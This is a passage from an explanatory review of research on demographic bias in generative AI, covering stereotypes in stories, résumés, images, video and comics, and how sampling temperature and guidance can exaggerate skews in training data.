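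The shortfall for Black workers is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion, because their real share is much smaller. They nearly disappear from many occupations, though in GPT-4's profiles they remain visible in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. Black workers had a negative score on the measure of exaggeration because the model produced hardly any of them, even in occupations where they are relatively common, whereas a negative score normally means that a model has softened a stereotype.

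The result for White workers is the reverse of what Shieh and colleagues found two years earlier, even though both audits included a version of GPT-4. The form of the request may explain the difference. A model writing a story has to choose a first name, and it tends to choose Sarah or John. When a profile has a blank for ethnicity, the model has to state one explicitly, and post-training may have taught it to avoid answering "White" every time. The audits also used different model versions and baselines, so this is only one possible explanation.

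Salaries in the generated text differed less by gender than real salaries do. In the occupations with usable data, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the models had a median gap of zero because they gave everyone in an occupation the same salary.

#### One at a time or all at once

Some tests have found far more even results. *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership* describes a trial in November 2024 in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude produced tables of instructors for simulation-based teaching. Women made up 50.0% of ChatGPT's instructors, 51.1% of Gemini's and 50.8% of Claude's. ChatGPT's instructors were also spread fairly evenly across four racial groups, from 28.9% White to 20.6% Hispanic.

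The format probably matters too. When a model writes the twentieth row of a table, the first nineteen are part of its input, so it can make the next one different. Van der Linden and colleagues deliberately prevented this. Separate requests are closer to what happens when thousands of people each ask for one character. A company that tests its model by asking for a list of fifty doctors could therefore find a balance that doesn't appear when its users each ask for one.

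The gender skew can be large even within one kind of task, and it does not always favour women. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, men made up 64.7% of the patients invented by GPT-3.5 and 92.8% of those invented by a model from the later GPT-4 series. The UK census figure is 49%.

### What comes with a single trait

The audits above mostly left the character's identity open. Le Jeune and colleagues instead specified one trait and recorded which others the model added. They combined 79 trait values, such as "Jewish", "low income" or "retired", with 36 situations, such as playing chess or being in a car accident, to make 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story of about 200 words per prompt, for a total of about 650,000 stories. Three smaller language models then labelled each main character's traits by majority vote. The researchers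 checked 30 stories by hand, and 4.8% of the models' labels contradicted theirs.

To find pairs of traits that occur together unusually often, they calculated the *lift*:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Lift is P(b | a) divided by P(b), where P(b | a) is the share of characters with trait b when the prompt specified trait a, and P(b) is the share with trait b overall. In an invented example, a model writes 360 stories about Jewish characters, and the character works in finance in 90 of them, or 25%. If 10% of characters across all religions work in finance, the lift is 25/10 = 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept a pair of traits if its lift was at least 2 and was unlikely to be due to chance.

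Lift compares a model's characters with one another, not with the real world, so it can't show whether the model exaggerates. It also misses defaults that apply to every character. If a model made every character a man, "man" would have a lift of 1 with everything. Associations with very common traits are also hard to detect, because a trait that half of all characters share can't have a lift above 2. This may be why the main results contain few associations from a job to a gender. When Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the lift requirement to compare languages, the link from administrative work to women appeared in all ten.

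#### Which associations are harmful?

The researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom, about 90% of them White, to judge which associations were harmful. Around eight people rated each association on a five-point scale, and an association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. By this rule, each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with around 200 benign ones.

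Some stereotypes recurred across many models. In all 23 models, non-binary characters disproportionately worked in the arts. In 12, characters in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish, and in 10, so were characters with high incomes. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. The models come from ten companies, so this overlap is hard to attribute to one company's mistake. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that it comes from similar pretraining data and similar post-training.

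The counts may be too high or too low. The list of harmful associations also includes some that many people would not call stereotypes, such as links from city life to having no children and from poor health to disability. With eight raters per pair, one or two votes can move the median. The prompt may also have inflated the counts, because it asked the model to reveal details of the character's background and suggested religion, education and immigration status, among others. An ordinary request for a story would not do this. However, British raters may have missed stereotypes that readers in India or Egypt would recognise immediately. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells testing of AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults that standard tests miss. They have released the stories and the code for others to check.

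Larger models did no better. The median number of harmful associations was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that users ranked higher on a public leaderboard had slightly more, although the evidence for that trend is borderline. Anthropic's models generally had low counts, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a near-perfect BBQ score.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to rate the associations, and the ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.62). Models rated gender stereotypes as somewhat more harmful than people did, and rated stereotypes about education, income, employment, religion and immigration as less harmful. Gender has long been a main focus of fairness research, so developers may have trained for it more. Many of the harmful associations in the stories involved education, income and employment,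 so a model used to screen its own stories would tend to underrate some of the most common problems.

#### Asking for fairness

Adding an instruction to the prompt made a small difference that depended on the wording. Le Jeune and colleagues used a separate set of stories to compare the plain prompt with two others, in which they asked for either "a focus on fairness and objectivity" or an unbiased story that did not rely on stereotypes.

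The models produced 94 harmful associations in total, both with and without the request for fairness. The request to avoid stereotypes still left 81, and that drop could be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in associations of all kinds, from 393 to 327, was clearer.

### The same model in ten languages

Native speakers translated the prompts by hand, so differences between languages are unlikely to come from clumsy translation. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost exclusively in languages that they associate with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch had the most similar sets of harmful associations.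 Dutch is not closely related to the other two, so a shared region is a likelier cause than shared vocabulary.

The language of the prompt also affects where the characters come from. Among characters whose origin was clear, 84% in Hindi stories came from South Asia and 80% in Portuguese stories came from Latin America. In English stories, more came from Latin America (37%) than from North America (33%).

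The generated stories contained more harmful associations with Christians in English than in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, even though Christians are the majority religious group in many English-speaking countries. These associations concerned poverty and schooling. In the English stories, 78% of the Christian characters were poor and nearly half were immigrants. The models linked Christianity to these harmful associations because of the kind of person they portrayed as Christian.

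Le Jeune and colleagues conclude more broadly that models adopt the prejudices of whichever culture the language evokes. They had predicted that a model would produce more harmful associations about a group in the language of a country or region where that group is a minority. As predicted, French stories had more about sub-Saharan Africans and Jews, and Dutch stories had more about people from the Middle East. But of the 26 comparisons with enough data, only 7 showed the predicted increase. Four showed a decrease, three of them for Christians, and 15 showed no clear difference. None of the comparisons for Muslims showed an increase. These results are patchy evidence that stereotypes follow local prejudice, although there is strong evidence that they vary with language.

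Testing only in English will miss many of these associations. More training text does not seem to remove them, since the models produced 150 distinct harmful associations in English, which dominates the web, compared with 171 in Italian and 157 in Arabic.

### Younger women on paper

*The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that résumés GPT wrote for women's names showed less experience than those for men's names. GPT gave Asian men computing jobs and Black and Hispanic women service jobs, and its résumés for Asian and Hispanic names often included signs that the applicant was an immigrant. The résumés were also conventional regardless of name, since all of them described recent graduates.

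*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a larger experiment, focused on age. Stereotypes about age are useful to test because they can be checked against real data. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The 16 female and 16 male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them.

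In the résumés, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The researchers also generated 2,700 résumés without names, and the applicants in these were older than the women and younger than the men. When the model chose the applicant's name and gender itself, the age gap was similar, at 1.3 years, so the particular names are unlikely to have caused the effect.

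The models exaggerated a real majority in the case of the nurses, but here the workforce had no age gap to exaggerate. Online material did have one. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and that older language models also associated women with youth in text. They could not trace the résumés to any particular source.

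In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault criticises AI companies for relying on filters that block biased material. Such filters can miss a gap like this one, which isn't visible in any single résumé.

The researchers then had the model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, more for men than for women. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. For each extra year of age, a man's predicted score rose about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. This difference is small, but it could still matter if an employer ranks hundreds of close candidates and interviews only the first ten. The scores do not show that the model would rate two identical résumés differently, because it had already made the women younger in the résumés it scored.

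## Which stereotypes appear in generated images, and are newer models better?

Researchers published several large audits of image generators in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues gave DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion prompts that named an occupation or a trait but no social group, and the images followed old stereotypes rather than the makeup of the current workforce. Smith and colleagues cite the prompt "a person stealing", which produced people with dark skin. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and other generators on 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and mostly white people. Bloomberg journalists raised similar concerns the same year. Developers have since released several new generations of these models.

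### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download. They tested ten historically male occupations and ten historically female ones. With each model, they made 100 images per occupation, 20 for each of five phrasings such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", for a total of 8,000 images. A program called DeepFace then labelled the person in each image as a man or a woman.

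| Model | Men in the images | Shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) | Mean stereotype score | Spread between phrasings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 28.9 | 9.6 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 32.5 | 12.0 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 29.1 | 13.3 |

The stereotype score is the distance between the share of men in the images and 50%, averaged over the 20 occupations. Women make up about half of the real workers in these occupations on average, so a model that matched the workforce would have drawn about 50% men overall.

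Some of the largest gaps are in jobs that mostly women do. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but the first three models drew women only about a fifth of the time. Only 31% of the hair stylists SDXL generated were women, compared with 92% in the workforce. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce but only 1% to 18% of those in the images, depending on the model.

The latest generation of models has almost the same stereotype score as the first, but the share of men in the images fell from 77% to 70%. With 2,000 images per model, chance is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. Both results can be true because the score gets worse with any distance from an even split, even when the real workforce is just as uneven. The same formula gives about 31 for the workforce figures that Gupta and Brown use, so a model that matched those figures exactly would score worse than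 SD 3 Medium.

All of the improvement came from the historically female occupations, where the share of men fell from about 60% in SD 1.5 to 45% in SD 3 Medium, although the real figure is 19%. In the historically male occupations, the share of men rose from about 94% to 95%, compared with 80% in reality. Among pilots, it rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models to 98%. The title is therefore accurate for SDXL, which was the most skewed of the four models, but overstates the bias in SD 3 Medium if the workforce is the baseline. There was no progress on race, as the share of white people rose slightly, from 57% to 62%.

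### Errors in the counting

The audit has several weaknesses that are common in this kind of research. The first concerns sample size. If a model draws men with probability p, and an auditor makes n independent images, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the square root is 0.05 and the margin is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. Of the teachers SD 3 Medium generated, 45% were men. Its true rate could be from 35% to 55%, so we can't tell from the audit whether it generates more men or more women as teachers. Of the 80 combinations of occupation and model, 16 were this close to an even split. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

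The figures on phrasing are weaker because each phrasing had only 20 images per occupation. In a sample that small, chance typically shifts the share of men by about 11 points when the true split is even, and by about 5 points when the true share is 95%. Much of the spread in the table could therefore be noise. Chance could also help explain why Gupta and Brown found more spread in historically female occupations, since those are nearer an even split. Their claim that newer models are more sensitive to wording needs a larger test.

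The automatic labels are another possible source of error. DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs. One of the two researchers checked 50 generated images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. Random errors wouldn't change the main result, but if the program mistook women in hard hats for men, it would create the same skew that the audit was meant to detect. Gupta and Brown also used a setting in which DeepFace returns a label even if it finds no face.

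The program assigns one of only two gender labels, and it does so based on appearance, because an invented person has no gender identity to check the label against. This kind of audit therefore can't measure how often a model depicts non-binary people.

The baseline can also be ambiguous. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the United States) or a maid (about 89%). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew cleaners as women between 8% and 20% of the time, which is too low by any of these baselines, but the gap could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points, depending partly on which baseline is used.

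Gupta and Brown made every Stable Diffusion image at 512 × 512 pixels. This size suits the two older models, but SDXL and SD 3 Medium were built for images of about 1,024 × 1,024. The smaller size could explain some of SDXL's poor result.

### Commercial generators

All four models are old and can run on a home computer. Gupta and Brown also made 100 images of five of the most skewed occupations with GPT-image-1, a commercial model from OpenAI. About 70% showed men, compared with 84% for the open models. This is only weak evidence that commercial models behave differently, because the test used one prompt phrasing and 20 images per occupation.

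*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested the January 2026 versions of two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", without giving an occupation, and each model made 400 images per prompt. Gemini drew women 94% of the time and GPT Image 29% of the time. The pooled figure of 62% is far from either model's result.

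The share of women in GPT Image's pictures also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced 1% women and "someone" produced 73%, and these samples were large enough to rule out chance. The two models were otherwise similar. DeepFace classed 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT Image's as white. The average apparent age was 27 for Gemini and 32 for GPT Image, and children and old people rarely appeared.

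Balestrio measured skin tone separately, by correcting each picture for its lighting and matching the main skin colours to the Monk scale, which has ten tones from light to dark. GPT Image's averages stayed around 3.5, while Gemini's ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1. Gemini's darker averages are weak evidence that it depicts more people with dark skin, because DeepFace classed none of its 1,600 people as Black. Makeup may also explain part of the difference, since Gemini drew mostly women, often wearing blush, which shifts the measurement toward darker tones.

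#### One adjective

Adding one word to a prompt can remove an image model's tendency to show mostly women. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, collected images from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL in March and April 2025 and labelled gender by hand. Women appeared in 73% of the portraits for "a person" but only 23% for "a competent person". For SDXL, the share fell from 88% to none of 64 images. Adding "warm" instead made almost no difference.

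The same model, SDXL, generated 81% men for Gupta and Brown's occupations. A company that tested it only with "a person" would conclude that it overrepresents women. Weinmann and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from developers' attempts to correct earlier bias. If so, those attempts affected the results for "a person" but not for the prompt about competence.

The language of the prompt also affects the images. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) used five models to generate 21,140 images of people in 151 occupations from English and German prompts. White people made up 68% of SD 3 Medium's faces with English prompts and 97% with German ones. For DALL·E 3, the share rose only from 43% to 46%, and the model generated about equal numbers of men and women. FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men, as it did for surgeons in the experiment by Vandewiele and colleagues.

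Klassert and colleagues also compared the models they tested with previous generations, using scores from an earlier study. The scores measure the average distance from equal shares of men and women. DALL·E 3 scored 0.195, compared with 0.198 for DALL·E 2, and SD 3 Medium scored 0.381, compared with 0.362 for an earlier Stable Diffusion model. Comparisons between separate studies are rough, but these give no sign of a large improvement.

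Unlike Gupta and Brown, they found no general exaggeration when they used German employment statistics as the baseline. However, those statistics covered broad sectors such as "Technical & Engineering", and a model can match a sector's average even if it draws too many men in one job and too many women in another.

#### Does a language model in the pipeline make it worse?

Many newer generators pass the prompt through a language model, which may rewrite it or encode it in more detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compares four open models of this type with four that use older text encoders. Each model made 10,240 images from 1,024 prompts, and AI judges labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, when every image shows the same group. It leaves out any trait the prompt specified.

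Models with the newer design generally did slightly worse. With one judge, the older designs scored between 0.81 and 0.84 (higher is worse), while two newer models, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, scored 0.86 and 0.87. The ranking depends partly on the judge, since with GPT-4o, the older FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.89 and SANA 1.5 scored 0.86.

The language model's standing instructions add gendered words to neutral prompts, but most of the skew remains without them. Removing them lowered the average scores of SANA and Qwen-Image by only about 0.01.

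When a prompt specified one trait, the models often added others. For "a female civil engineer", they tended to draw white women with blonde hair. Similarly, in the previous section's stories, one trait of a character made others more likely.

Prompt rewriting is harder to study in commercial services. Balestrio could see only the prompt and the finished picture, so the results can't separate the effect of any rewriting from that of the image model.

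### Same job, different picture

Image models usually produce a woman firefighter when a user asks for one, but she may be smiling at the camera while the man in the matching picture holds the hose. An audit that only counts women would miss this difference.

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in four open image generators. They made 50 pairs of pictures for each of 20 occupations. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, and their prompts differed only in the word "man" or "woman". A vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and writes text, was instructed to describe each picture without inferring gender. It then answered yes-or-no questions about pose, gaze, activity, clothing and objects.

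In all four generators, men were more often shown doing the job, while women were more often idle or posing. Men were more likely to have tools of the trade, such as a mop or a judge's gavel, and also watches and glasses that the prompt didn't call for. Women smiled more. They also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, with average gaps between 1.8 and 9.1 years. In three of the generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid jobs. Women were also younger than men in the résumés that Guilbeault and colleagues studied.

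The images still showed the describing model whether the person was a man or a woman, so its descriptions may contain stereotypes of their own. Chakraborty and colleagues partly guarded against this by using separate programs to detect objects, body position and age.

The difference in posture seems to come from the job. When the prompt specified a man or a woman but no occupation, both just posed. Women still looked younger in these portraits and more often had bare shoulders, though the difference in bare shoulders disappeared once the model put them in work clothes. One generator also changed the setting with gender, placing a male hairdresser in a barbershop.

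Newer models did not do better on this test. Chakraborty and colleagues summarised how differently each model depicts men and women in pose, activity, framing and objects as a standardised gap, where 0 means no difference. The gap was 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 0.61 for version 3.5. The comparison is approximate because the scale depends on how much each generator's pictures vary.

Weinmann and colleagues found milder differences in plain portraits from the three systems they tested. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture and women's 10%, a difference that psychologists have linked to how competent a person seems. The systems varied a great deal, with everyone smiling in DALL·E's portraits and almost nobody in Midjourney's.

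#### Who gets to be attractive?

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. In a sample of 1,374 faces, 550 American raters found the faces from every generator with enough images more attractive than photographs of real people.

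Automated measures show newer models becoming more realistic, but human raters see less improvement or none. On automated measures, Midjourney's gap over real photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, while in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. For OpenAI, the automated gap nearly halved between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, but the gap in human ratings fell only from 2.06 points to 1.81.

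The models made some groups more attractive than others. The three automated measures disagreed about which group ranked highest, but all put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, with Nigerian faces last. The scoring programs may favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, white faces outscored Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and by 0.61 in the generated images. Bias in the scoring can't easily account for the extra difference, so the generators probably flatter white people more than Black people.

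### Video and comics

Researchers have audited generated video much less than generated images. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 3,660 five-second clips with the first version of OpenAI's Sora, including 30 for each of 17 occupations. They used CLIP to measure how closely the clips for each occupation resembled clips of men or women, and of white or Black Americans. They did not count how many men and women appeared.

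The larger men's real share of an occupation, the more its clips resembled men (a correlation of 0.93), and the pattern for race was similar (0.83). The occupations were therefore in roughly the right order, but the clips could still strongly exaggerate the differences between them. Human evaluators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips for occupations such as doctor and engineer, where CLIP had found only a small or medium lean toward men. Work clothes seem to have distorted CLIP's measurements. Even the clips for the five occupations chosen for their association with Black workers, such as bus driver and janitor, leaned toward white people on average.

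A model must specify more about its characters in a comic or storyboard than in a single photo. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, gave six models 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt described two people but did not specify which of them did something, such as failing to help. The researchers labelled the images by hand according to whether they followed the stereotype, reversed it or were neutral. For the four commercial models, 26% of photos followed the stereotype, compared with 36% of storyboards and 44% of four-panel comics.

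Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that comics are less often neutral because a story usually has to show who did what. Neutral images fell from about 62% of photos to 18% of comics. Images that reversed the stereotype rose from about 12% to 37%, faster than images that followed it. Among images that weren't neutral, about 69% of photos followed the stereotype, compared with 54% of comics.

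The comics contained stereotypes that these labels don't capture. A truck driver who failed to help was shown as confused or incompetent, while an optometrist who failed to help was shown as too busy. Clothing was stereotyped in every format, with North Korean defectors repeatedly shown in worn-out clothes.

GPT-Image-2 was no better than GPT-Image-1.5 in the comics. It followed the stereotype in 40% of the English comics and 49% of the Korean ones, compared with 39% and 43% for GPT-Image-1.5. Each percentage is based on about 70 images and has a margin of error of around 12 points, so the two models may well be equally likely to follow the stereotype.

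The two open models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, produced 94% neutral images, mostly because they failed to draw the people and events in the prompt. A model that leaves out one of the two characters can't show that character in the worse role, so this kind of test makes weaker models look fairer than they are.

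## Do models exaggerate what they learned, or only repeat it?

Researchers often write that generative models "amplify" bias, but they use the word for three different comparisons. The outputs may be more skewed than the training data, more skewed than the world, or more skewed than what people produce when given the same task. Take the invented country from earlier, where women are 48% of scientists but only 30% of the scientists in the training pictures. Suppose also that people there describe a woman 20% of the time when asked to describe a scientist. A model that draws women as 30% of its scientists matches its training data. It underrepresents women compared with the workforce, but it is less skewed than the people are.

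A developer can correct a model that only repeats skewed data by changing the data, but a model that exaggerates would produce skewed outputs even from data in the right proportions. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, point out that Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's outputs with real-world statistics, which can't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or only replicated it. Smith and colleagues define amplification as a shift away from the training data, but they list Bianchi's study as an example even though its baseline was real-world statistics.

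Most of the audits in the last two sections compared models with the real workforce, and the results depended on the model. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) also found differences between models. Gen-4's images were about 44% further from an even gender split than American labour data. At that rate, an occupation that is 70% men would be 79% men in the images. Images from Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 were closer to an even split than the real workforce is.

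### Engineers in captions and in prompts

Comparing outputs with training data is harder, because researchers have to find the right training examples. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made this comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts and sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. They then used a program to label the people in both sets as men or women. Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training images but about 10% of those in the generated images.

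Their measure of amplification is:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive result means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. For engineers, the generated images are 40 points from an even split and the training images are 25 points from it, so the result is 15 points. The average for version 1.4 was 12.6 points, excluding occupations where the majority switched from one sex to the other.

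Much of this gap came from the way people write captions. They mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job, as in "male nurse". In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. Women made up about 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender, but only about 10% of those whose captions didn't. The share in the generated images was also about 10%, so the model had correctly learned that a picture captioned only "engineer" usually shows a man.

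Captions and prompts can also differ in what a word refers to. Training captions with the word "president" included the presidents of a business association and a basketball team, but when prompted for "a president", the model seemed to draw heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made a second correction, picking the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. The table shows the average amplification in version 1.4 before and after both corrections.

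| Prompt | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of a… | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| A portrait photo of a… | 17.6 | 8.7 |
| A photo of a… smiling | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| A photo of a… at work | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Average | 12.6 | 4.4 |

The remaining gap was statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for the other two. Some of it may come from differences in wording that the corrections missed.

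To remove those differences altogether, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts. The average gap fell to 0.7 points. This average understates the model's tendency to exaggerate, because about 60% of the captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always follows it. For captions that left gender out, the gap was 2.1 points. Both gaps are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance.

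The correction explains the skew, but someone who types "an engineer" still gets 10% women from a model whose training images of engineers showed 25% women. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts. Their result is easy to misquote. Smith and colleagues, for example, cite the 25% and 10% figures as amplification without mentioning the correction.

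The study covers only gender bias in two versions of Stable Diffusion, an old model. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts, and CLIP's training data is private, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from that data.

### What learning does by itself

Seshadri and colleagues also raise a puzzle about training. A model learns by fitting its data, so it is not obvious why it would exaggerate. In text models, training penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "his" comes next in 75% of similar passages and "her" in the other 25%. If the model gives "his" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

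−0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.75, where it equals 0.56. A model that exaggerated to 90% would have a penalty of 0.65. Smith and colleagues write that image models often exaggerate skews to minimise their training objective, but a perfectly trained diffusion model would also reproduce the proportions in its data, so exaggeration has to come from imperfect learning or from something outside this kind of training.

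Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators on celebrity faces and fashion photographs, with no captions, prompts or guidance. They then compared how often each labelled attribute appeared in 10,000 generated images and in real photographs from the same collection. For attributes that are simply present or absent, the diffusion models' frequencies differed from the real ones by an average of 0.7 percentage points on faces and 1.0 on clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the average differences were 3.3 and 4.7 points.

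The labelling program partly explains the larger figures. If many faces are close to the program's cut-off for a "pointy nose", a tiny change in all of them changes the label on many. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the size of each shift, not its direction, so we can't tell from the results whether the models exaggerated majorities. But a shift of one point in either direction is too small to account for the large skews in commercial generators.

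Girrbach and colleagues found that simple counts in the training data account for 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two models. This is good evidence that outputs follow the data, but it doesn't settle whether the models exaggerate the bias, because a straight line would fit just as well if a model doubled every skew in the data as if it copied every skew.

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study what happens during training, cites experiments on classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories). The classifiers amplified bias mainly when they could recognise a person's group more easily than the category they were supposed to learn. It is speculation for now, but if generators behave similarly, they would be prone to amplifying bias about occupations, since a face usually gives more clues about sex than about profession.

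### How temperature sharpens a skew

Even a text model that has learned the proportions perfectly will exaggerate them if the software samples at a low temperature. With temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a choice between two words, this means:

new odds = (learned odds)^(1/T)

Suppose the model has learned to write "his" 75% of the time and "her" 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, so "his" appears 90% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned odds unchanged, and a temperature of 2 lowers them to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

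If the model had learned the workforce's exact proportions, a temperature of 0.5 would produce a slope of 2 in the line that van der Linden and colleagues fitted across occupations. The temperature would not change which group was the majority in an occupation, and an even split would stay even.

This is only true when the model is choosing between two words, because temperature acts on words, not social groups. Suppose the next word in a story is a first name. The model gives 6% to each of ten men's names and 40% to "Sarah", so it has learned to write about men 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, each man's name has a weight of 0.06², or 0.0036, and Sarah has a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, so men's share falls to 18%. At zero, the model always chooses Sarah. A low temperature can therefore reverse a majority if the minority's probability is concentrated on one name. This might explain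 why the majority sex in some generated occupations was the opposite of the real one, though other explanations are at least as plausible.

A temperature of 1 does not guarantee the proportions of the training text, because post-training may already have narrowed the model's answers.

### How guidance does it in pictures

Diffusion models have no temperature in this sense, but the guidance scale can have a similar effect. During training, the software occasionally withholds the caption, so the model learns to estimate noise both with and without one. When it makes a picture, the software computes both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

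guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here w sets the strength of the guidance, and w = 0 leaves the estimate with the prompt unchanged. (Some software counts from 1 instead, so its setting is w + 1.) Each estimate points toward pictures that the model considers more probable. If combining the estimates had the same effect on the finished pictures, the odds of getting a man would be:

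guided odds = (odds with prompt)^(1 + w) / (odds without prompt)^w

Suppose the model has learned that 70% of people in pictures captioned "a lawyer" are men, and that people in pictures in general are evenly split between men and women. The odds of a man are then 7 to 3 with the prompt and 1 to 1 without it. With w = 1, the guided odds are 49 to 9, so about 84% of the pictures show men. With w = 3, about 97% do.

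The denominator matters when the training pictures overall are not evenly split between men and women. Suppose 75% of the people in a model's training pictures are men, but only 60% of those in pictures with a certain caption are. With w = 1, the odds of a man are 1.5² divided by 3, or 0.75. Because men are less common with this caption than in the training pictures overall, guidance reduces their share from 60% to 43%. In this approximation, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the average picture, which is often a stereotype but need not be.

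Real diffusion models follow the formula only roughly, because the software combines the two estimates while the picture is still full of noise, and the many small pushes don't add up exactly to the odds above. Roos and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own background colour in 90% of the pictures. According to the formula, strong guidance should have given nearly every picture its digit's usual colour. This happened for the digits from 0 to 5, but the usual colours of the others became less common than they should have been. Grey, the usual colour for 9, vanished completely. Grey is the average of all the colours, so Roos and colleagues suggest that the guidance was pushing the pictures away from it.

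### Experiments with a known skew

The coloured digits are useful because the researchers know the exact proportions in the training data without searching billions of captions. Roos and colleagues tested guidance on a simpler set with two digits and two colours, and on a set of faces in which 95% of the people labelled "young" were women and 95% of those labelled "old" were men.

The same trained model produced outputs that were more skewed than its training data with strong guidance, but less skewed with weak guidance and fewer sampling steps. This is the clearest evidence that a generator can exaggerate the skew in its training data. It also means that a trained model has no single level of bias, so audits are hard to compare unless they report their sampling settings.

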